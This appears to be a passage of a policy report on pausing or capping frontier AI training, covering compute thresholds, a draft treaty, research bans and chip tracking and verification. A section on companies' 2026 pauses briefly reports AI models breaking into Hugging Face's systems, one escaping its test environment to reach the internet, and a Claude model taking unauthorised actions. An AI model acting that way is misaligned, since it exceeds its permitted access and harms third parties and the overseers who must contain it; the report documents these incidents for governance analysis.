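The technical body may make exceptions to the ban for activities it considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, and may also allow supervised training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Its officials would then have to make the same kind of judgment as a regulator deciding what counts as safety research.

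### How low the limit is

The limit is far below the computation used for the leading models of 2026, and below that of several models that anyone can download.

| Model or run | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Under 10^23 | Under 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 | 20 |
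| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10^26 | Under 100 |
| A run at Aguirre's proposed cap | 10^27 | 1,000 |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model needs either, so they chose a cautious compute limit that leaves some room for better algorithms. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what countries already had. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and other naval powers had to scrap dozens of warships.

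The limit is less severe than the table suggests, because developers now get more from each operation. The draft uses an older estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model as good as GPT-4 would fit under the limit 33 months after GPT-4 appeared, around the end of 2025. At the newer estimate of a factor of six, it would have taken 20 months. The agreement would therefore probably allow new models of about GPT-4's ability, if inspectors approved their training methods.

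### What existing models may still do

Companies could keep running, in monitored data centres, the models they had when the agreement took effect. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many had been released for download, so governments could not have withdrawn them.

The limit on further training of these models is lower, at 10^23 FLOP, which would rule out some of the reasoning training that brought large gains in 2025. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was trained from DeepSeek-V3 with reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much computation as pretraining, or around 6 × 10^23 FLOP, six times the limit. However, the draft applies the limit to each run and does not specify whether successive runs on one model count together toward it. A negotiated text would have to settle this, or a company could seek approval for the same improvement in ten smaller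 steps.

The permission to keep running old models also depends on an assumption that is now less plausible. In August 2025, the authors judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance AI development much just by running. They warned that once companies had trained a model that could automate much of AI research, governments would need more invasive controls on inference as well as a ban on training. According to Anthropic, Claude now leads 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. A government adopting the draft today would need to add a rule about using existing models for AI research, perhaps like the restrictions in the previous section but without a date on which newer models become available.

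### Changing the limit and ending the halt

The technical body, under a director-general, would propose changes to the thresholds. An executive council, initially only the United States and China, would oversee it, and each member could veto its decisions. If waiting would be dangerous, the director-general could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

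Scher and colleagues value the consensus requirement because it makes the rules hard to weaken. But it also makes them hard to tighten, and they would need tightening as algorithms improved. Suppose someone found a way to build a dangerous model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The director-general could lower the limit to 10^23 that day, but if either government objected, the limit would return to 10^24 a month later. It would be safer to let an emergency reduction stand until both governments agreed to reverse it.

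The agreement has no end date, and its articles contain no test for lifting the ban. In the accompanying text, the authors suggest some possible conditions:

- researchers have solved alignment problems successfully for years, and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence;
- governments have strong controls against misuse and the spread of dangerous models;
- a single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

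Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. None of these conditions has a numerical threshold, although the ban itself sets many. Because each has a veto, the United States or China could also prolong the halt by denying that the conditions had been met.

The authors think the halt might last decades. They accept that a pause of about five years could reduce the risk substantially, but they do not know how hard alignment will be, and they think it is easier to shorten a long halt than to extend a short one. A country could leave with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment.

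### Three other designs

A treaty proposal from 2023 sets the same upper limit, 10^24 FLOP, which it calls the moratorium threshold, but it bans countries from possessing or using systems above the limit as well as developing them. Read literally, it would have required OpenAI to switch off GPT-4, whereas the 2025 draft would let the model keep running. The 2023 proposal also bans human-level AI, however little computation it takes.

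The 2023 proposal also has a danger threshold of 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who develops or uses a system between the danger and moratorium thresholds must show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. By the 2025 draft's arithmetic, sixteen H100s would reach the danger threshold in under 18 hours, so the rule would cover much university research. Member countries would review the moratorium threshold at least once a year. They would also negotiate to create an international agency, which could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely.

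*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", which would build the limit into the supply and design of chips. The paper does not commit to a specific threshold. Experts would revise the threshold whenever a model matched earlier ones on a broad set of tests with less computation, leaving a margin for error in the tests.

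One of their mechanisms, offline licensing, shows how the button might work. Each chip would stop after a set number of operations unless the regulator issued a new licence. An H100 running at a third of its top speed performs about 2.9 × 10^19 operations a day, so a licence for 10^21 operations would last 35 days. If the regulator stopped issuing licences, every chip would stop within five weeks. But a simple limit would count all operations, including those that answer customers' questions. To stop training but leave ChatGPT running, the regulator would need to know what each chip was doing before renewing its licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could introduce a version through software updates within a year, though a skilled attacker might bypass it. Tamper-proof hardware would take several years.

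The simplest design is the AI Futures Project's rule that a company must use all its computation to serve outside customers. It has no FLOP threshold, so nobody has to decide how large a dangerous training run is. It is also stricter than the other designs for the companies it covers, because it leaves them no computation for small experiments. The 2025 draft permits experiments below 10^22 FLOP unless they involve prohibited research. But the AI Futures Project's rule applies only to frontier companies, and the law would have to define those broadly enough to cover a new competitor.

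The group thinks the US government could impose such a pause almost immediately, and regards it as a stopgap until better rules are ready. It would like the pause to allow safety research, but that would again require distinguishing safety research from capabilities research. An international pause would be harder to introduce quickly because countries would want stronger proof that others were complying. Without preparation, each country might have to temporarily shut down most of its AI chips.

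| Design | What it forbids | What may continue | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 draft agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Existing models, and supervised training from 10^22 | The United States and China agree |
| 2023 treaty proposal | Developing, possessing or using systems above 10^24 FLOP | Regulated development and use from 10^21 | An international agency finds compelling evidence of safety |
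| Compute Pause Button | Training above a limit that experts revise | Whatever the regulator licenses | The regulator raises the limit |
| All computation for customers | All other computation at frontier companies | Existing models, for customers | A longer-term rule replaces it |

### From banning training to banning research

Better algorithms would weaken a ban on large training runs, as they weaken any fixed compute ceiling. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues use, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today could be trained within their limit in just over four years. At the sixfold rate, it would take about two and a half years.

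Monitoring would fail sooner. As algorithms improved, governments would have to lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters to keep the same control over secret training. At the threefold rate, the limit would fall from sixteen H100s to about five after one year and two after two years. At the sixfold rate, it would reach a single chip in about eighteen months. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

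Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years' progress at once. Governments might have little warning of a similar discovery during a halt. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that hardly needs specialised chips.

The draft restricts some AI research. Its authors say this is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative if the halt is to last. The restrictions cover research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. They also cover methods of training across scattered clusters, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips, since a more efficient data centre is easier to hide. Officials would class each kind of restricted research as either controlled, meaning allowed under supervision, or prohibited.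 Governments could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain unrestricted.

### Finding forbidden research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways governments could check or strengthen compliance, but leaves open which research they should forbid. Scher starts from the problem that about half of the algorithmic improvements Barnett catalogued needed no more than about eight H100s to develop, and he knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

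The task is easier because many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers often have to test them on bigger clusters, which are easier to detect. It also helps that few people, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, can advance the frontier. To find secret projects among them, Scher relies mainly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, who might receive money or asylum for their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has awarded them over $2 billion since 2010.

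Organisations with the skills to do forbidden research, such as OpenAI, would declare themselves and accept closer monitoring. AI systems would read their code and alert human inspectors only if they found something suspicious. Other options include resident auditors, advance registration of research plans, and monitoring software on employees' computers. Scher also mentions lie detectors but acknowledges that scientists have not shown them to be reliable.

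Reviewing the code for every large training run would be a particularly useful check on secret research. A secret group might find a better algorithm on a few hidden chips but want a large, monitored cluster to train a powerful model with it. Inspectors could spot the unfamiliar method and refuse permission. The review would not detect the original research, but it would make the results much less useful. It would fail if the group had a large secret data centre, or if the algorithm was so good that a small cluster was enough.

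Banning the research would discourage most people from doing it. Scher guesses that total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls this speculative. At the sixfold annual rate, a tenfold saving in computation takes about 15 months. With 10 per cent of the effort, it would take nearly 13 years if progress fell in proportion. But progress might fall less than effort, because the people who carried on might pursue only the best ideas. If progress depended on the square root of effort, the same saving would take about four years. A research ban could therefore make a halt last much longer without making it permanent.

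The estimate also assumes that people do the research. Scher expects AI systems to do much of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or inform on it. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people, but AI systems are easy to copy and harder to find. Scher would therefore also restrict the development and spread of models that can do AI research. One suggestion is to cap code at 5 per cent of a model's training data. Restrictions would be much easier to impose before such models existed.

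### Objections to a research ban

The most serious objection is that governments would gain the power to decide what scientists may study and publish. The draft would let officials interview researchers and track where they worked, and Scher expects that penalties could include prison. He warns that governments could misuse these powers for political repression, or suppress legitimate research through poor implementation. The draft argues that superintelligence could concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. That is a reason to accept some risk of abuse, but it does not make abuse less likely. Whistleblower protection and automated code review are less open to abuse than monitoring individual researchers, so a government could start with those.

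In the United States the ban might also be unconstitutional. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside government. The courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The draft also cites American controls on cryptography, which lasted until 1996, but they are a discouraging precedent because the government's attempt to restrict the RSA algorithm failed.

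It would also be hard to decide which research to restrict. Officials could reasonably have classed the work that produced training with human feedback as restricted, since it improved capability as well as safety. Under the 2025 draft, the halt is supposed to end when alignment research succeeds, but researchers might never meet that condition if the rules prevented them from trying new ways of training models. Officials could class such work as controlled and allow it under supervision, but they would have to predict which results would also increase capability. Scher admits that this is inherently difficult.

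### The companies' own pauses in 2026

No government has ordered a halt, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both stopped some of their own training. OpenAI acted after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached the level of cybersecurity capability that OpenAI's safety policy calls "critical".

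OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Some of this training had resumed by the time of publication, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence of alignment. Many other jobs involving Astra were on hold until more secure environments were ready, with priority given to safety research. OpenAI had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20 per cent as much computation as the inference it monitored.

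During the pause, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and its statement did not mention halting pretraining. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Sam Altman still expected to release new models soon and said the pause would affect later ones, according to 刘's *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

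The September pause seems to have been broader. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026) reports that on 20 September OpenAI halted all training, evaluation and tool use of its top models after one escaped its test environment and reached the internet. This account is a machine-written summary of a report in The Verge, so its details are less certain than those of the August pause.

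Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, writes that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, in one of which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Its later delay of at least six weeks instead postpones a run that has not begun, the pretraining of its next model, which is now due to start in January. Delaying pretraining does not by itself leave chips idle, since a company can use them for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving customers. Amodei opposes a general pause but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, a judgement Anthropic would make itself.

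Outsiders could confirm little about the summer pauses. 刘 reports that some commenters asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could see, and others suspected marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI's investors were unhappy with its growth at the time, which made a real pause more damaging to the company but also gave OpenAI a motive to find a respectable explanation for disappointing results. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were also dealing with a voluntary federal review, but the government had not published its details.

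Test scores would not have shown whether the pauses happened. At the recent rate of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a two-week pause would have left the score about half a point lower than otherwise, even if all progress had stopped, and a six-week delay about 1.6 points lower. Both differences are smaller than the 3.2-point margin of uncertainty around o3's score. To confirm a pause this short, someone has to see the company's records. Anthropic's winter delay should be easier to check than the summer pauses because the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They could see whether the run had started if Anthropic gave them access to its training records.

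## Locating and counting AI chips

Embedded evaluators can check a company's training records only for the chips they know about. A government that limits computation therefore needs an inventory of AI chips, whether it imposes a speed limit or a halt. How thorough the inventory must be depends on the smallest cluster that could break the rule.

### The smallest cluster that matters

During training, an Nvidia H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its top speed in 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of 1,000 would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in

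10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14 per second) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days.

By the same calculation, 30,000 H100s would take about 97 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. Scher and colleagues assume a more skilled violator, who trains in 8-bit arithmetic at half the chips' peak speed and so gets about 10^15 operations a second from each. A thousand chips would then reach 10^24 FLOP in less than 12 days. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic, so an inspector planning for the worst case should use them.

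A violator who can wait needs fewer chips. About 290 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and about 80 would do it in a year. The table gives the cluster size needed for a 100-day run at several limits. The last two columns give the cluster size that could later train an equally capable model if algorithmic efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year.

| Limit in FLOP | H100s for a 100-day run | Same ability a year later | Two years later |
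|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 48 | 8 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 480 | 80 |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 4,800 | 800 |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 48,000 | 8,000 |

Faster chips also reduce the number needed. If a new chip did the work of three H100s, 97 of them could replace the 290, and Nvidia already sells 72 chips in a single rack. Rules therefore use H100-equivalents as their unit. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s applies to memory as well as speed. It covers any group of chips that share a site, have fast connections between them, or work together on one job.

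Inspectors enforcing a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP could begin with sites that use as much electricity as a small city, while the draft treaty would require them to find clusters a thousand times smaller.

### Records from the factory onwards

Chips are easiest to count where companies make them. Inspectors would mainly need to watch TSMC, which makes the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the only firms that make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Under the draft treaty, inspectors would start counting when these firms make the parts, and follow each chip through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) consider this enforceable for now, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build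 in secret.

Factory records can describe a chip accurately but list the wrong buyer. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. China also has a growing chip industry, and foreign inspectors could enter its factories only with Beijing's agreement.

Inspectors would track every transfer of chips after the first sale. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the move. Broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report a thousand working chips as scrap and install them elsewhere. Inspectors could compare owners' declarations with the sales records of chip companies and of server makers such as Dell and Supermicro.

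Customs data offer a further check. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites research that used existing trade statistics to identify countries through which smugglers route semiconductors. These statistics can reveal suspicious flows of goods, but they don't show where a particular chip went or record resale within a country.

Knowing the first buyer may not be enough to locate chips either. Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, was a major Nvidia customer when it faced allegations of helping to supply restricted chips to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that US Commerce Department agents investigated for months before the case passed to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until 23 November 2026.

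People who take part in such deals can sometimes provide information that is missing from the records. A bill that has passed the US Senate would give informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected from smugglers. Its sponsor's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

### Finding the chips already sold

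Tracking new chips does not account for those that companies have already bought. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and has traced 15.7 million, or 78 per cent, to their corporate owners. It has identified the buildings for only about 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. An inspector who knows which company owns the chips can demand to see them, so ownership records are the natural place to start.

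For chips whose owners stay silent, inspectors would have to look for the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the visible signs disappear as a site gets smaller:

- **10,000 H100s** draw about 10 megawatts and fit in some 2,000 square metres. They need cooling towers or large chiller plants. Only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is suspicious in a satellite image.
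- **1,000 H100s** usually need only air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building. Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have the same equipment.
- **100 H100s** fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

In the main test of satellite detection, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. It missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure rests on this single analysis of public images. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller data centres.

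Electricity records have a similar limit. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, unlike most businesses, but so do refrigerated warehouses and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 mining sites, some larger than 10 megawatts. A hidden 100-kilowatt cluster, which could run about 100 H100s, uses no more power than each of millions of ordinary commercial customers. Utilities must also agree to share their records, and a government hiding its own project would stop them from doing so.

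All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide chips. A government could put its chips in a converted aluminium smelter, which already has heavy power lines, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every smelter. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of even 100,000 H100s would be difficult, but they cannot fully rule it out.

Compared with the table above, these results are fairly encouraging for a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP or more. An illegal run in a single building would initially need 29,000 H100s, well above the minimum that satellites can detect. A year later, 4,800 might be enough to train an equally capable model, and inspectors could no longer rely on satellites. For a limit of 10^24 FLOP, they could not rely on satellites even at the start.

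### Following chips instead of hunting for buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to rely mainly on tracking chips and their supply chain. A covert data centre may be hard to detect, whereas few companies make AI chips. Chips are also more closely tied than buildings to the computation that the rule is meant to control.

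Their other reason is distributed training, in which one model is trained across several networked data centres. Twenty sites with 1,500 H100s each would have 30,000 in total, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 97 days if the connections did not slow training. Each site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Companies now prefer a few large data centres because they are more efficient, but a group breaking an agreement would have good reason to accept lower efficiency. Inspectors who had tracked the chips would notice 30,000 missing however the group divided them.

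Scher and Thiergart also want governments to look for data centres. Inspectors cannot use chip records to find chips that were never recorded, and a government might help falsify its own country's records. Satellite images give foreign inspectors evidence that doesn't depend on that government's honesty.

Good tracking also makes the search easier. If every new chip is recorded, inspectors need to find the hidden stock only once, when the agreement begins, rather than searching for as long as smuggling continues.

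### Bringing chips into declared data centres

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need them kept in places they can revisit. The draft treaty gives countries 120 days to put every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility. Countries would register each cluster's location, the types and number of its chips, their serial numbers and how they are connected, and would update the register every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours.

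Owners would keep their chips. Clusters of more than 10,000 chips could usually stay where they are, with cameras and other monitoring added, but those with fewer than 1,000 would have to move to a larger site, where the owners could use them remotely. Governments could offer cheap electricity as an incentive or buy the chips.

Authorities would monitor the largest clusters first because these could break the limit soonest and are the easiest to find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They allow two years for the rest, which contradicts the treaty's deadline of 120 days. A country could make every effort to find its small clusters and still be in breach for most of those two years. Negotiators would do better to write the staged dates into the treaty, though a slower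 schedule would give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

Most of the world's AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so the early stages would cover most of the stock. But a violator of the 10^24 limit needs only a few hundred chips, so covering a high percentage of chips is not much reassurance. If inspectors registered 99 per cent of 20 million chips, 200,000 would remain unregistered, enough for almost 700 clusters of 290.

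Recounting chips is simpler than locating them. Inspectors can visit a declared site, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately, without new technology. Nuclear inspectors already work in a similar way, with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals around the world.

At a large site, inspectors could check a random sample. Suppose a data centre has declared 100,000 chips and secretly removed 1,000. If inspectors pick 300 serial numbers from the register and look for each chip, the chance that they find at least one missing is

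1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent.

If the owner removed only 290 chips, the chance of detection would fall to 58 per cent, and inspectors would have to check about 1,030 chips to restore it to 95 per cent. They should also have each chip prove its identity electronically, because anyone can print a serial number on a dummy chip.

### Location from signal delay

Inspectors cannot visit every site, so engineers have looked for ways to check a chip's location remotely. The leading method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip replied, and the delay sets a maximum distance between that chip and the server.

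No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, since the signal travelled both ways. In optical fibre, where signals travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, the limit is nearer 400 kilometres. A reply from a chip in Beijing, more than 4,000 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. Timing replies to several landmark servers in different places narrows down the chip's location.

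This makes the method harder to fool than internet addresses or GPS readings reported by the equipment, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. It is also cheap. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne judged delay-based schemes the most promising and expected several dozen landmark servers to cost less than $1 million over several years. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* estimates that good accuracy worldwide would require fewer than 500 of these servers. Engineers have already demonstrated a basic version on H100s, and manufacturers could add it to existing chips through a software update, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026).

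The location estimate is approximate, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route and each millisecond of unexplained delay adds about 100 kilometres of fibre to the estimated distance. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports legislation on chip tracking, gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country, though it may not distinguish Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles away.

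That precision suits export controls much better than a limit on training. It is enough for an exporter to tell whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. But an inspector enforcing a halt also wants to know whether someone has moved the chip from a declared data centre to a warehouse ten miles away, and such a short move would hardly change the delay.

A thief who extracted a chip's secret key could copy it to another device at the permitted address. That device would send correct replies while the real chip was used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem, and current chips may not be able to stop a capable government from extracting the key. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet. The regulator would see that the chip had stopped replying but not where it had gone, so the rules must treat a missing reply as grounds for an inspection. Owners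 of older chips can refuse the software update. Scher and colleagues suggest including it in essential security updates, which might persuade private owners to install it, but not a secret government project.

A chip's location also does not show who is using it. A Chinese company can rent time on a chip that has never left Malaysia. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November 2026, but checking compliance requires evidence about customers and their work.

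### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

The United States is close to requiring some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a way to track the location or monitor the inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

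The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent was needed to attach it to the annual defence bill. The chip bill is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

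The Act may not lead to signal-delay checks on every exported chip. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) also accepted periodic on-site audits, or certificates from American companies that kept secure control of their chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says nothing in it should be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that stops a chip from working outside a permitted area. The bill would therefore help the government find diverted chips but not disable them. It also covers only exports, whereas a speed limit on OpenAI or Anthropic would need an inventory of chips inside the United States.

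Nvidia belonged to an industry group that had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will keep checking chips at customers' sites and that the free software already monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is about half of one per cent of the 20.2 million chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

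Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or what will happen to operators that refuse. Operators have to install the software on their own machines. The software can monitor chips of the H100's generation, but Nvidia offers its strongest check, attestation (signed proof that a chip is genuine and unaltered), only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Many of the chips already smuggled therefore can't be attested, and their new owners are unlikely to install the software anyway.

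### How many chips are missing

Estimates of smuggled chips vary widely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, diverted to China in 2024. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into the country in total.

Koopmanschap and Barten instead estimate how many chips worldwide have no known owner. Of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI could not trace to a particular company, it attributes 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to a mixture of small firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million. They use this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, though a cluster that large may not exist.

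These estimates should not be added together. A smuggled chip may be in a well-known Chinese company's data centre, and a chip of unknown ownership may have been bought legally by a small firm. If China joined an agreement, it could declare the smuggled chips along with the rest, and it would have a reason to if the agreement promised not to punish past purchases. The important number to estimate is how many chips holders would still conceal under the agreement.

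The next table gives what such a hidden stock could do in 100 days if its holders could use it as one cluster.

| Hidden H100s | FLOP in 100 days | Compared with a ceiling of 10^26 | Compared with a halt at 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^24 | 3% | 3.5 times |
| 10,000 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 35% | 35 times |
| 140,000 | 4.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 times | 480 times |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 × 10^27 | 35 times | 3,500 times |

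A group with 10,000 hidden chips would gain little by cheating on a speed limit of 10^26 FLOP, because it could legally train a larger model in the open. Under a halt, it could secretly train a model 35 times over the limit while everyone else had stopped. Undeclared chips are therefore a much greater problem for a halt, and negotiators might have to accept that they could not rule out small violations.

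A speed limit that restricts how a company divides its chips is more sensitive to hidden chips. Under the AI Futures Project's rule, a company with 500,000 chips could use 25,000 for capabilities research. If it hid another 25,000 and used them for the same purpose, it would double that research while its declared figures still looked correct. Its suppliers' sales records and its electricity bills would be the best evidence of the hidden chips.

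The hidden stock should shrink over time, because AI chips typically last only a few years and good tracking would prevent replacements. But better algorithms would let the remaining chips do more useful training. If a fifth of the hidden chips fail each year while algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold, the chips left after one year could do nearly five times as much useful training as the original stock could at the start. Without limits on algorithmic research, a hidden cluster that was harmless when the agreement began could become dangerous before its chips wore out.

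## Checking what the chips are used for

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. The same chips can train a model or run one for customers, and how much inspectors need to learn depends on the rule. Under a halt that lets existing models keep running, they need to know whether any training is happening. A ceiling in FLOP permits training, so they must work out how much computation has gone into a single model, perhaps over several months and at several sites. Under an allocation rule, which reserves shares of a company's computation, they need to know whom each job served and what it was for.

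The table ranks the rules from easiest to hardest to check.

| Rule | What an inspector must establish | Why it is easier or harder |
|---|---|---|
| All chips off | Nothing is running | A power meter is enough |
| Halt with existing models running | No chip is training | Training leaves physical traces |
| FLOP ceiling | The total computation behind each model | The inspector must measure every job and link related ones |
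| Minimum share for customers | Who received the output | Work for customers and for staff can look identical on the chip |
| Limits on AI research | What each job was for, and sometimes which model did it | Someone has to judge the purpose |

This order assumes that the inspector cannot trust the company's records. An auditor who can read them may find the customer share easier to check than a FLOP ceiling, because sales to customers produce invoices. The size of the limit also affects how much an error matters. An inspector who overlooks 10^24 FLOP would miss a violation of a halt at that level, but the same amount is only 1 per cent of a ceiling of 10^26.

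### Switched-off chips and resident inspectors

Inspectors can already use a meter, seals and a camera to confirm that chips are powered off, and therefore not computing, without learning anything about the owner's models. The owner loses the use of the chips, so the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues keeps shutdown as a fallback for hardware that inspectors cannot otherwise verify. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once chips are together in monitored buildings, the operator can cut the power to all of them from a single point. They therefore expect control of known chips to remain feasible even as the number of chips needed for a violation falls.

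Seven of the eight proposals they compared also rely on on-site inspectors. Scher points to a precedent in the United States, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspectors can trace cables and make sure that no chips leave, but they can't tell what a rack of servers is computing by looking at it. To learn more, they must read the code and the job records, which means the company gives up a great deal of secrecy, since anyone who reads its training code can reuse the ideas elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart observe that greater access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. Governments in a hurry could therefore start sooner by giving up some secrecy.

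### Slowing the links between chips

To train a model together, chips must keep exchanging gradients, the corrections each chip calculates for the model's adjustable numbers. Chips doing inference, which means running a trained model to answer customers, need to send out little more than text. Scher and Thiergart would use this difference to convert a data centre to inference only, by dividing its chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links leading out.

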